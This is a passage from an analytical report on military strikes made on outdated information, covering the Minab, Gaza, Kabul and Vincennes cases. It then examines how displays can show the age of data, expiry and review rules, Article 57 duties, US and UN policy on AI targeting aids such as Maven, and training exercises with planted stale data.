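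Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. The crew had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and were already in a fight, and the investigation concluded that they had unconsciously distorted what they read to fit an attack. The crew also had evidence against an attack. The captain of the Sides had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. A crew member on the Vincennes looked through the airline timetable, but it was out of date because the flight had left 27 minutes late.

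Kahn and colleagues interpret the case as people rejecting a correct system. Fogarty's finding that Aegis worked as designed and the recordings that show the aircraft climbing both support that interpretation. But the system was hard to read correctly because the large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. If Fisher and Kingma are right, whoever looked up 4474 believed the system and got accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

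Both readings could be correct, each for different members of the crew. Some may have disregarded a correct altitude because they expected an attack, while another trusted a number whose meaning had changed. A general instruction to trust the system more would have helped only the first group.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who or what fired | Information carried forward | Who had better information | Role of automation |
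|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Tomahawk cruise missiles | A military label at least nine years out of date | An analyst in 2019; anyone with recent images | Unnamed officials report overreliance on Maven; other sources say commanders bypassed automated warnings |
| Gaza, 2024 | Armed drone | A sighting of gunmen during the delivery | The charity and the officers who had its plan | None reported |
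| Kabul, 2021 | Armed drone | Possibly, that no children were in the courtyard | Ahmadi's employer; the CIA, too late | None reported |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crewed warship | A track number and the position of an identification window | The captain of the USS Sides | The system recorded a civilian climb; the crew misread or disregarded it |

The information that misled people was between about a minute and a decade old, so no single age limit would have prevented all four attacks. A ten-minute limit might have stopped the commander in Gaza from relying on the earlier sighting of gunmen, but at Bandar Abbas the information was already out of date after 90 seconds.

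The cases also differ in how much another look at the target would have helped. At Minab it would almost certainly have saved the school, provided that somebody examined the building as well as the surrounding base. In Gaza the crew was already watching the convoy and needed to know its plan more than it needed more video. In Kabul another look could have revealed the children, but probably not Ahmadi's innocence. The Vincennes crew had current data on the airliner throughout, but needed to be sure which aircraft each reading referred to.

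In all four cases, as at Sangin, where the analyst's doubts never reached the pilot, somebody outside the immediate decision had information that could have prevented the deaths or at least raised doubts. Hindsight makes such information look more decisive than it was at the time. The officers on the Vincennes had only a few minutes to weigh the Sides's judgement against several reports from their own crew. Like the Patriot investigations, these cases can't show how often people act on old information without harm.

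Automation bias plausibly contributed only at Minab and, for whoever trusted the reused track number, on the Vincennes. Even there, a competing explanation is that people overrode a system that was right. The Patriot shootdowns are clearer examples of overtrust in a machine. In Gaza and Kabul, as far as the public findings show, people formed a belief and kept relying on it without help from software.

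## Showing operators how old the data is

A freshness indicator is a display element that tells the operator how old a piece of data is, and one might have prevented some of these errors. On the Vincennes, for example, a note beside the identification window could have warned the operator that nobody had moved the window for 90 seconds. Some indicators still leave the operator a good deal of work, and a badly designed one can make old data look new.

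### Kinds of freshness indicator

A timestamp shows when an observation was made, so the operator has to subtract it from the current time to find the observation's age. If the timestamp is in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the operator may also have to convert time zones. For example, if a report is marked 09:14 UTC and a clock in Kabul reads 13:52, the operator has to know that Kabul is four and a half hours ahead of UTC to work out that the report is eight minutes old.

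A running age counter does the subtraction and shows "8 min". The format matters even when people have no other task. In an experiment with weather radar images, 21 participants used timestamps to judge how old the images were and which of two was newer. They were fastest and most accurate when the image showed its age directly, however long the delay. They were slowest, and often wrong, with UTC times and a long delay. They only had to read and compare times, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a counter would change an operator's decisions.

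The operator's own computer has to run the counter that shows the image's age. If the aircraft calculates the age and sends it with the image, the counter stops when the link fails, and a ten-minute-old image keeps the label "2 seconds".

If old symbols fade or turn grey, an operator can pick them out at a glance. But shading is imprecise, since few people could tell from a shade of blue whether a position is three minutes old or six. Fading is also risky for friendly forces. A patrol that has stopped reporting could be anywhere nearby, which calls for more caution, yet its symbol becomes harder to see. If the software eventually removes the symbol, the map shows empty ground where the patrol may still be.

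An uncertainty circle covers the area an object could have reached since the last observation. It converts the age of the data into a distance, which an operator needs to judge whether a patrol might be close to a target. The circle depends on an assumed speed, so it will be too small if a patrol on foot gets into a truck. It also can't show a change of status, such as people entering a building, because a building doesn't move and its circle never grows.

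An expiry alert sounds or flashes when an item passes a set age. Operators don't have to keep checking the item's age, but they may miss or dismiss the alert while busy, so the item should stay visibly marked afterwards.

Operators may be unable to see that video has frozen, so the software has to warn them. It can time the gap since the last frame arrived and put a coloured border around the picture after, say, one second. Checking whether the picture has changed would work less well, because live video of an empty courtyard hardly changes either. The timer would miss faults in which frames keep arriving but aren't current, such as when a camera hangs and repeats one image or a recovering link plays a backlog of old frames. To catch those faults, the camera has to put a capture time in every frame, and the operator's software has to compare it with the current time.

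### How one map system handles age

The Team Awareness Kit, or TAK, is US government map software that soldiers, firefighters and others use to share positions. Its messages follow a format called Cursor on Target. The *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide* (Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues, 2009) lists the fields that every message must have, three of which are times. "Time" is when the sender generated the message, "start" is when the information becomes valid, and "stale" is when it stops being valid. The guide's sample message describes a hostile military aircraft and goes stale after two minutes.

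The stale field lets the sender, who usually knows most about the object, choose how long a report stays valid. A sender could choose a day for a bridge and two seconds for a car. The receiving software then has a simple rule for when to change the symbol. But a slow clock on the receiving device would keep a symbol looking valid for too long. The "time" field may also be later than the observation.

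A more serious limitation is that one set of times covers the whole message. The message includes both the sample aircraft's position and the code that marks it as hostile, but no required field records when anyone last confirmed the identification. Developers could add that time as an optional detail, but every receiving system would need to display it.

The sample message also gives a position error of 45.3 metres, and that figure doesn't grow as the message ages. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second would cover 12 kilometres in the two minutes before the message expired, so a display that kept drawing a circle with a 45-metre radius would make the position look far more certain than it was. The guide describes the figure as a one-sigma error, so if errors follow a normal distribution, the circle would contain the true position only about 39% of the time even at the start.

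Products that use the format set very different time limits. In WFTAK, the version for US wildfire crews, a symbol turns grey after five minutes without an update, and users can set when it disappears or choose to keep it. Every half second, Skydio's X10D drone sends the positions of the people and vehicles it is tracking, and these go stale after two seconds. The drone also sends its own position every half second, but that stays valid for 60 seconds, so about 120 reports in a row could go missing before another user's map marked the drone's position as stale.

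Skydio's software resends hand-placed markers every ten seconds, also with a 60-second limit. If each repeat gets a new stale time, as the manual implies, a marker placed in the morning will look current for as long as the controller keeps transmitting, even if nobody has looked at the place again.

Some items have no working time limit. According to a reply in *MMA Data/Perimeters?*, a discussion on Colorado's TAK forum, wildfire perimeters sent from the Android version stayed on the map until somebody deleted them. The state's team switched to a sharing method that removes old perimeters after 48 hours.

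An interface can also show the age of data only where operators have to look for it. The *ATAK Software User Manual* (2026) describes a profile card, opened from the contacts list, that shows a contact's last reported time. An operator who assumes the contact's position is current has no reason to open the card. The manual also describes a setting that smooths video by buffering some of it before playback, and notes that this adds latency. Operators who use the setting therefore see older video.

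### When the displayed age is wrong

Showing the wrong age for data can be worse than showing none, because it gives people a reason not to check. The best-documented case comes from civil aviation, where pilots of small aircraft can receive weather radar images in the cockpit. Some firms advertised these images as "real time", according to CNN's *NTSB* (2012). A computer on the ground assembles each image from several radar sites, and the age on the display counts from when it assembled the image. The radars may have scanned the storm several minutes earlier, and some parts of the image may be older than others.

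The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued a safety alert in June 2012 about data being older than its displayed age. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash near Bryan, Texas, repeats the alert's main figures. In extreme cases, the oldest data on satellite services could be up to 15 minutes older than the displayed age, and the oldest data on a separate broadcast service could be up to 20 minutes older. The board did not think gaps this large were typical.

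The Texas crash happened on the night of 19 December 2011. A pilot flying four passengers to Waco was using the images to find a way around storms. At 21:42 an air traffic controller warned him that he was heading into heavy weather. He answered that he was already in it and would try to get out. Radar contact ended two minutes later. The left wing had broken off, and all five people died.

The NTSB matched the radar image nominally timed at 21:45 to a scan that began 7 minutes and 18 seconds earlier. Creating the image for the cockpit took another 1 minute and 4 seconds, so the total delay was 8 minutes and 22 seconds. The display presumably counted only the last step and showed an age of one minute. The image would have placed the line of showers a mile east of the aircraft's path when the aircraft was already in a very strong shower. The report's opening summary describes the displayed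 weather as only a couple of minutes old, which doesn't fit this calculation. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, puts the last three images at six, seven and almost eight minutes old, though the display presumably showed each as one minute old.

Storms in the area were moving at about 45 knots, which is three quarters of a nautical mile in one minute but more than six nautical miles in 8 minutes and 22 seconds. A pilot who allowed for the displayed age would have left far too small a margin. The NTSB listed reliance on outdated images as a contributing factor in the accident.

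The safety alert cited a second crash, in which the age of the image probably mattered less. In March 2010 a medical helicopter crashed in a thunderstorm near Brownsville, Tennessee, killing the pilot and two nurses. CNN reported that the weather data available to the pilot was about five minutes old. The storms were moving at 61 knots, so they could have been five nautical miles closer than the image showed. But the pilot knew they were coming and thought he had about 18 minutes to get home before them, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary ERA10MA188*, which reproduces the NTSB's findings. The board attributed the crash to his decision to fly. Showing the correct age of the image also would not have fixed the mistake of a colleague on the ground, who had estimated the storm's speed at 25 miles per hour when it was about 70.

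Pilots had other warnings about the delay. According to the owner's manual for the display in the Texas aircraft, the radar images were not real-time and were for long-range planning only. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* notes that pilots now have ample guidance on the delay, but that some with these displays still fly into thunderstorms. Not all of them will have misjudged an image's age. Still, a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for showing the data's correct age on the screen. The display could count the age from the oldest radar scan in the image, or label the image "assembled 1 minute ago, radar data up to 9 minutes old".

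### What designers recommend and what experiments have tested

Doroftei and colleagues, the Belgian researchers who studied counter-drone displays, recommend several of the indicators described above, including fading halos or gradual colour changes for old tracks. They also want the last-seen time shown on the map itself, so that TAK users would not have to open a profile card to find it. They suggest a small timeline beside each track, showing when sensors detected the object, lost it and found it again. An operator who saw a gap in the timeline would know that the system may have picked up a different object.

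Their other main idea is to make checking quicker. When an operator selects a track, the system should automatically point a camera at it and show the latest image beside the track's recent history. An indicator is much more useful if the operator can act on it in a second or two.

The paper draws on simulations, systems in use and a series of European counter-drone trials. It concludes that showing data freshness and uncertainty speeds up understanding and reduces errors, but it doesn't report the number of participants, error rates or a comparison with a display without the indicators. The researchers kept the systems anonymous to protect the companies and agencies in the trials, so readers can't trace a recommendation to a particular result. Their advice is best read as the judgement of experienced observers.

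The measures they propose for future trials also leave out the main question, whether operators notice that a track is old. They cover how fast operators acknowledge an alert, get a camera onto a track and verify a threat, as well as false alarms and how well the display handles many tracks. A team that quickly verified the wrong object could still do well on all of these measures.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five controlled experiments on a related question, whether people perform better when an automated system reveals more about its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Information about the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments adding more information made it worse. Only one experiment measured people's awareness of the situation. Showing the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes improved it,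 but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

Effects on trust and ease of use were also inconsistent. In one experiment, trust rose only when the system showed its uncertainty, while in another, showing its reasoning raised trust and showing its uncertainty did not. People in one experiment found a display that included uncertainty information more usable, but in another experiment the information made a display less usable. The extra information did not seem to slow people down or increase their reported workload.

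These experiments are only indirect evidence about showing the age of data, because "12 minutes old" is easier to understand than a system's confidence in its own plan and takes up little space. But the experiments suggest that designers can't assume more information will help, and should test how much to show.

### Choosing when the display should change

Designers who use a greyed symbol or an alert have to decide at what age it should appear. They can start from the error they are willing to accept and work backwards, by rearranging the formulas for movement and change of status given earlier. For position,

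age limit = (tolerable error − sensor error) / speed

If a display should change once an object could be more than 30 metres from its symbol, and the sensor is accurate to within 9 metres, the object can move 21 metres before the display should change. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that distance in 15 seconds, and a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers it in 1.4 seconds.

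For a building, the designer chooses a tolerable chance that its status has changed:

age limit = −(average time between changes) × ln(1 − tolerable chance)

If one person enters every 20 minutes on average and the tolerable chance is 5%, the limit is 20 × 0.051 minutes, or just over one minute. The same calculation gives a limit of about one year for whether the building is still a barracks, if such buildings change use once every 20 years on average.

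| What the operator needs to know | Tolerance | Age at which the display must change |
|---|---|---|
| Where a vehicle is | 30 m | 1.4 seconds |
| Where a person on foot is | 30 m | 15 seconds |
| Whether anyone has entered a building | 5% chance | 62 seconds |
| Whether a building's use is unchanged | 5% chance | 1 year |

The longest of these limits is more than 20 million times the shortest, so no single threshold could suit every case. With WFTAK's five-minute limit, a walker could be 420 metres from the last reported position, a vehicle could be 4.5 kilometres away, and there would be a 22% chance that somebody had entered the building. Five minutes may be adequate for seeing roughly where fire crews are, but it would be dangerous for deciding whether a road is clear of friendly troops. A limit of 1.4 seconds would be too short for a feed with a two-second delay, because every item would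 be too old on arrival and every symbol on the map would be grey, leaving the operator unable to tell fresher data from older data.

The same feed can also be good enough for one object and not for another. In the earlier example of a feed that updates every ten seconds, the data is between 2 and 12 seconds old, so a walker's position never reaches its 15-second limit, but a vehicle's is always past its limit. A warning cannot fix this for the vehicle, so the display should show clearly that the operator needs live video or a faster sensor.

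The right limit depends on the decision as well as the object. If nobody may be within 300 metres of a strike, a friendly patrol whose symbol is 500 metres from the target has a margin of 200 metres, or 191 after allowing for the sensor's error. The patrol could cover that distance in about 2 minutes and 16 seconds on foot, or 13 seconds in a vehicle. If its symbol were a kilometre from the target and it was on foot, the position would stay good enough for more than eight minutes. Software given the proposed target could calculate these limits for every friendly symbol nearby, and warn the crew only about patrols that could have reached the danger area.

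These limits allow a 5% chance that somebody has entered, which may be far too high when that person could be a child. At 1%, the limit for the building falls from 62 seconds to 12, so in practice someone has to keep watching it. The designer should also assume a high rate of entry and subtract the weapon's flight time from every limit.

### Clutter, repeated alarms and false reassurance

Showing two ages for each of 100 symbols adds 200 numbers to the map, most of them unimportant. Doroftei and colleagues suggest small cards that expand when the operator points at a track, and software that groups low-priority tracks when the screen gets crowded. But the display shouldn't hide age until someone asks for it. A reasonable compromise is to mark every item that has passed its own age limit, and to show exact ages only for the selected target and anything close to it.

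Alarms can quickly become a nuisance even when the limit is sensible. For example, 40 people on foot who each report their position every ten seconds send 240 reports a minute. If the network loses 2% of these, nearly five go missing every minute. With a two-second delay, each loss would let a position reach 22 seconds old, past its 15-second limit, and set off an alert that clears within seven seconds. Operators would hear almost 300 alerts an hour and would probably stop responding, since the pilots whose aid was prone to false alerts responded slowly to theirs.

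A quiet change in the symbol would be enough for these short gaps, with a sound only when someone is about to act on the item. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend combining alerts that occur close together and limiting repeated alerts from the same track. Grouping matters most when a link fails and every position reported over it expires at once, because one message that the link is down is more useful than 40 separate warnings.

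Their advice to keep low-confidence alerts unobtrusive needs an exception. Confidence in a track falls as the track ages, so a system that makes uncertain items less prominent could hide the ones an operator most needs to check. When a friendly patrol could be near a target, the display should make the patrol more prominent as its position data gets older.

An indicator can also falsely reassure operators when a target's position is recent but its identification is old, as with the white pickup described earlier. Skydio's drone labels every subject it starts tracking as unknown, and a user can change the label later. If someone marks a truck as hostile and the label stays with the track, a display that shows a single age beside the symbol would read "less than 1 second", however old the identification was.

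Showing the two ages separately requires a rule about what resets each one. An age should reset only when a new observation bears on the fact it applies to. Resending a marker, correcting a spelling or copying a record into another system should not reset either age.

Even an accurate indicator can encourage omission errors. Once operators know that old items turn grey, they may assume that any item that isn't grey is safe to act on. If the software has no date for an item, it should show the age as unknown and never leave the symbol looking normal. Operators also need to know what the indicator doesn't cover, because an item with a correct age may still have been misidentified from the start.

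### A test for any indicator

A good indicator of data age changes how operators use old data without making them reject good fresh data. To test this, experimenters could randomly assign operators to displays with or without the indicator and show everyone the same mix of old and fresh data. They could then report the results for old and fresh data separately, because a single accuracy score could hide a large increase in unnecessary rejections.

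The earlier feed of 1,000 items has 900 fresh items, of which 99% are right, and 100 old items, of which 60% are right. In this invented example, operators with no indicator of the data's age accept 90% of both kinds. Each of two indicators cuts acceptance of old items to 40%. The first hardly changes how often operators accept fresh items, but the second makes them suspicious of the whole feed.

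| Display | Fresh items accepted | Old items accepted | Wrong old items avoided | Good fresh items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 810 | 90 | – | – |
| First indicator | 801 | 40 | 20 | 9 |
| Second indicator | 540 | 40 | 20 | 267 |

Both indicators prevent the same 20 errors on old items, but the second also causes operators to lose 267 good fresh ones. The two would score equally in an experiment that used only old items.

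Operators should also be able to ask for another look, because many old items are still correct. In the example, 30 of the 50 extra old items that operators reject were correct. If operators check those 50 items instead, and the check is reliable, they avoid the 20 errors and keep the 30 correct items. Experimenters should therefore record how often operators look again and whether they do so mainly for old items. Some test items should combine a new position with an old identification, because an indicator that shows only one age could pass the rest of the test and still fail on those items.

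## Rules, checks and training that stop action on old data

A display can show that an item is old, but somebody still has to notice the warning and act on it. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders received warnings that their intelligence was years old and went ahead anyway. Rules can do more by blocking approval until somebody has done a check, and by catching old data long before it reaches an operator.

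### Identifications that expire

Under an expiry rule, the software withdraws a "hostile" label after a set time unless somebody identifies the object again. The symbol changes to "unknown", and nobody can approve an attack on it. The hostile label on the white pickup described earlier would expire even if the truck's position was up to date.

The main cost is camera time. If a label lasts L minutes and renewing it takes r minutes, then

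number of targets one camera can keep identified = L / r

If each target's identification label expires after ten minutes and takes 30 seconds to renew, a camera that does nothing else can keep 20 targets identified, but only four if labels expire after two minutes. A commander who wants shorter time limits therefore needs more cameras or fewer targets.

When a hostile label expires, the crew should lose permission to attack, but the protection given by a friendly label should stay after the label expires, and the protected area should grow. If a patrol's friendly label lapsed without this rule, the patrol would appear as an unknown symbol and somebody might attack it.

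Operators could defeat the rule by pressing "renew" without looking, much as reviewers reportedly revalidated the Minab school. The software can make this harder by requiring them to attach a new observation. It should also enforce the rule automatically, because the second look ordered after the first Patriot shootdown relied on people's memory and failed. All this evidence comes from cases in which a label lasted too long. It includes no trials in which shorter-lived labels reduced errors.

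### A fresh look with a specific question

A fresh-look rule requires a new observation of the target within a set time before a strike is approved. It catches changes that a time limit on the target's identification would miss, such as a family entering a building that is still a barracks. If a drone's camera is already on the target, the look may take ten seconds. A distant building may need a new satellite image, which could take hours or days.

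The rule should state what the observer has to find out. At Minab, an observer asked whether the target was still there would have said yes, because the building hadn't moved. Asking what the building was now used for would have drawn attention to the painted walls and the playground. Even then, crews may fit what they see to what they already believe, as in Kabul. The evidence that a fresh look helps is therefore much stronger when the danger is that the scene has changed than when the danger is that the first identification was wrong.

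A fresh look also starts to go out of date immediately. At the rate of entry used earlier, the chance that somebody goes in between the last look and impact is 10% if that look comes two minutes before impact, and less than 1% if it comes ten seconds before. Crews who can still divert the weapon after releasing it should keep watching.

### Confirmation from a separate source

In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that the method used to locate the agency was badly flawed. Planners had checked the target against several databases, but Tenet said none of them had the correct location of the embassy, which had moved in 1996.

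Suppose that each of two sources is wrong about a share p of buildings. If the second source copied a share s of its entries from the first and got the rest independently, then

chance that both are wrong about a building = p × (s + (1 − s) × p)

If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and neither copies the other, both are wrong at once 1% of the time. If the second source copied half its entries from the first, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. If it copied all of them, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second check adds nothing.

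It is useful to check whether a source would have changed if the building's use had changed. A local map listing for a school would probably pass this test, but a legal review based on the target file would not. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list and that experts expected a building identified as a school to be removed from it. But a lawyer who reads in the file that the building is a naval facility has no reason to object.

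Human Rights Watch (2026) says US forces have improved their targeting in recent years by using multiple intelligence sources, consulting teams that advise on the civilian environment, and confirming before approval that a target is lawful. It doesn't separate the effects of these measures, so its account supports the combination more than independent confirmation alone.

An internet search or a call to the officers who hold an aid convoy's plan takes minutes. These sources can also be wrong, and an enemy could invent a clinic to protect a base. A disagreement between sources should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone decides.

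### Somebody with the authority to stop

Before the Belgrade strike, an intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but nobody halted the attack. The analyst at Sangin also raised doubts with people who didn't pass them on. A rule can address this failure by giving one person the power to stop a strike and giving everyone with relevant information a direct line to that person.

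In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. This would make it easier to establish who decided, but it might not stop many strikes, because a commander responsible for both the pace and the accuracy of a campaign has a reason to approve doubtful targets. The power to stop a strike should probably go to someone who isn't responsible for getting through a target list.

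That person also needs separate information. In Skitka's experiment, pairs watching the same display made as many errors as individuals. Someone whose only job is to check the date and origin of each identification seems more likely to help than a second person looking at the same screen. The check can be quick, but any stop delays action until the doubt is resolved.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. At five minutes per review, checking 1,000 targets at five stages before the strike would take about 417 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 35 people. Operators under pressure would probably spend only seconds on each review. One careful check of what a building is used for now would be more useful than five quick approvals of the same file.

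In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened after grave civilian harm. A pause would keep commanders from using the rest of a faulty target list while they look for the fault. But by Hudson's account, Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so pausing everything that relied on it would have halted the campaign. A narrower rule could suspend only the targets that share the suspected fault, which after Minab might have been buildings whose use nobody had confirmed in five years.

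### Review dates and corrections

Most of these checks happen in the last hours before a strike, when time is shortest. A review date moves the work earlier. Somebody must confirm each target record by its review date, and if nobody does, planners can't put the record on a strike list.

The benefit depends on how often reviews happen. If buildings change use once every 20 years on average, and each review catches every change, then with R years between reviews

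average share of records out of date = 1 − (20 / R) × (1 − exp(−R / 20))

For an invented database of 10,000 records, with one hour per review and 1,700 working hours per analyst per year, this gives:

| Time between reviews | Records out of date, on average | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 11.5% | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 21.3% | 0.6 |

Six analysts is a small number for an armed force, but real reviews may take much longer than an hour, and a real database may be far larger. Staff could review records of sites near homes, schools and hospitals every year and those of remote sites less often.

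The available evidence shows the harm from a lack of reviews more clearly than the benefit of review dates. Before the Iran war, analysts could not update all the information in time, according to The New Arab. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. It also quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, calling targeting a moribund career field. Shanahan could barely find people to fill such jobs in 2017. If nobody is available to do the reviews, a review date will block valid targets as well as wrong ones, and commanders will press for exemptions.

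Corrections also need a route into the official database, which the 2019 note about the school lacked. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. A note could place a hold on the official record, which takes seconds, until a named person resolves it. This would be safer than letting every note change the record automatically, since some notes will be wrong. Strike lists would have to be checked against the live record at approval, because a hold can't protect a building whose coordinates somebody has already copied into a slide.

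Minab supports this link more strongly than it supports any other remedy, because somebody had already found the right answer and had more than six years to pass it on. But nobody has published how many such notes analysts file or how many are right, so the number of mistaken holds is unknown.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main legal duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not civilian or specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, though its manual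 on the law of war also requires feasible precautions.

The article sets no maximum age for information. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. A missile crew with a minute to decide can check less than a planner with a year, so relying on a ten-year-old record might satisfy the duty for the crew but breach it for the planner.

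It is less clear how far back the duty reaches. If it covers only the last hours before a strike, planners in the Minab case could argue that nobody had time to recheck 1,000 targets. If it also covers the upkeep of the target list, the US military had years to check them. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, on behalf of the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, leaned towards the broader view. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. Orenstein (2026) similarly argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law requires learning and reform after Minab to prevent another failure.

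Another open question is whose knowledge counts. An analyst knew about the school, but the commanders apparently did not. In the Belgrade embassy case, the tribunal committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. That view concerned individual guilt, and a state may still be responsible for a failure spread across its agencies. If an armed force could plead ignorance of its own analysts' notes, it would have little reason to link its databases.

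Article 52 of the Protocol adds that, in case of doubt, attackers must presume that a school or a house isn't being used for military purposes. An undated record of military use raises no doubt, so a reviewer has no reason to apply the presumption. A note such as "Military use last confirmed in 2013" would provide one.

### US policy and the international texts

The January 2023 text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or to break off or seek further input from the operator. The time limit restricts how long the weapon may operate but not how old the target information may be, so a missile sent to the wrong building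 because of old data could still comply if it arrived on time.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war began, describe the directive as the principal US policy on lethal autonomy. They note that it doesn't cover decision-support systems and want the Pentagon to extend it to those systems.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding statement from 2023. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote its provision that states should train personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This covers someone approving a target from Maven, not only someone operating an autonomous weapon. The declaration sets no standard for the training, so a one-hour lecture might satisfy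 the provision.

A United Nations expert group has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 text, also quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, included a call to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Later drafts, through August 2026, were similar overall, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September, 76 states supported using the text as a basis for negotiations.

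In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva did not open those negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will continue its work until 2028, and the conference left it to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

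Even a binding version might do little about old target records. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under that wording, a system that recommends a target for a person to approve falls outside the rules, even if the person approves it in seconds. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the latest draft's characterisation and not to narrow it.

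### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for new rules. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source intelligence about civilian activity, and the command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

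Comparing dates across thousands of records is slow and dull for people but easy for software. A program could list every target whose last image on file predates a fence visible in newer imagery, or whose address matches a school on a public map. The Decoder mentions a proposal to check targets against Google Maps.

The objection is that staff will treat the absence of a flag as clearance. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and that the software flags 16 of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Then

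targets flagged = 16 + 0.05 × 980 = 65

If each check takes an hour, checking only the flagged targets takes 65 hours instead of 1,000 and leaves four wrong targets among the 935 unflagged ones. Suppose staff used to review the whole list and catch half the errors, leaving ten. The software is then a clear improvement, even if staff stop checking unflagged targets. But if they stop and the software catches only 40% of the errors, 12 remain, and the list is worse than before even though it has passed a more advanced check. If staff keep reviewing the unflagged targets as carefully as they used to, the software helps in both cases.

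No such figures are public for Maven. The nearest evidence on harm is Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis of early US military AI in Somalia. It finds that civilian harm rose when AI targeting arrived, and no evidence that the AI reduced it. That doesn't show that the software caused the rise, since other things may have changed in the campaign. Those early tools also weren't built into the kind of record check that Central Command now describes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook the school for a target is too narrow, because the software is one part of a larger targeting infrastructure. On this view, the usefulness of a flag depends on the staff and procedures that deal with it.

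Under the new arrangement, Maven cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases, so a discrepancy it finds could stay in Maven while the official record keeps its old label. That is nearly what happened to the analyst's note in 2019. Officials stress that Maven doesn't remove targets by itself, so commanders can still bypass a flag, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. A link to the databases would address the first problem, and an automatic hold would address the second. Speed could weaken the checks further. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets.

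### Exercises with planted old data

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Telling them about automation bias is unlikely to teach them when to do so. They need practice at spotting old data, and commanders need to know how well they spot it.

The best support for letting operators experience automation failures in training comes from a small experiment. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with help from an automated aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. The participants weren't soldiers, and the aid's errors were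 wrong diagnoses rather than old data.

An exercise could train operators to spot stale data by including a map symbol for a patrol whose radio has died, a clinic still listed as a barracks, a frozen video feed, and a vehicle with a current position but an hour-old identification. Participants would know that some items were out of date, but not which ones. Organisers would have to keep the planted items off every operational system, since a false record left behind after an exercise could lead to a strike.

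Some of the old items planted in exercises should be hard to spot, and some exercises should contain only a few. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A unit that catches nearly every old item in an exercise full of them may do much worse in a week of real operations when only two appear.

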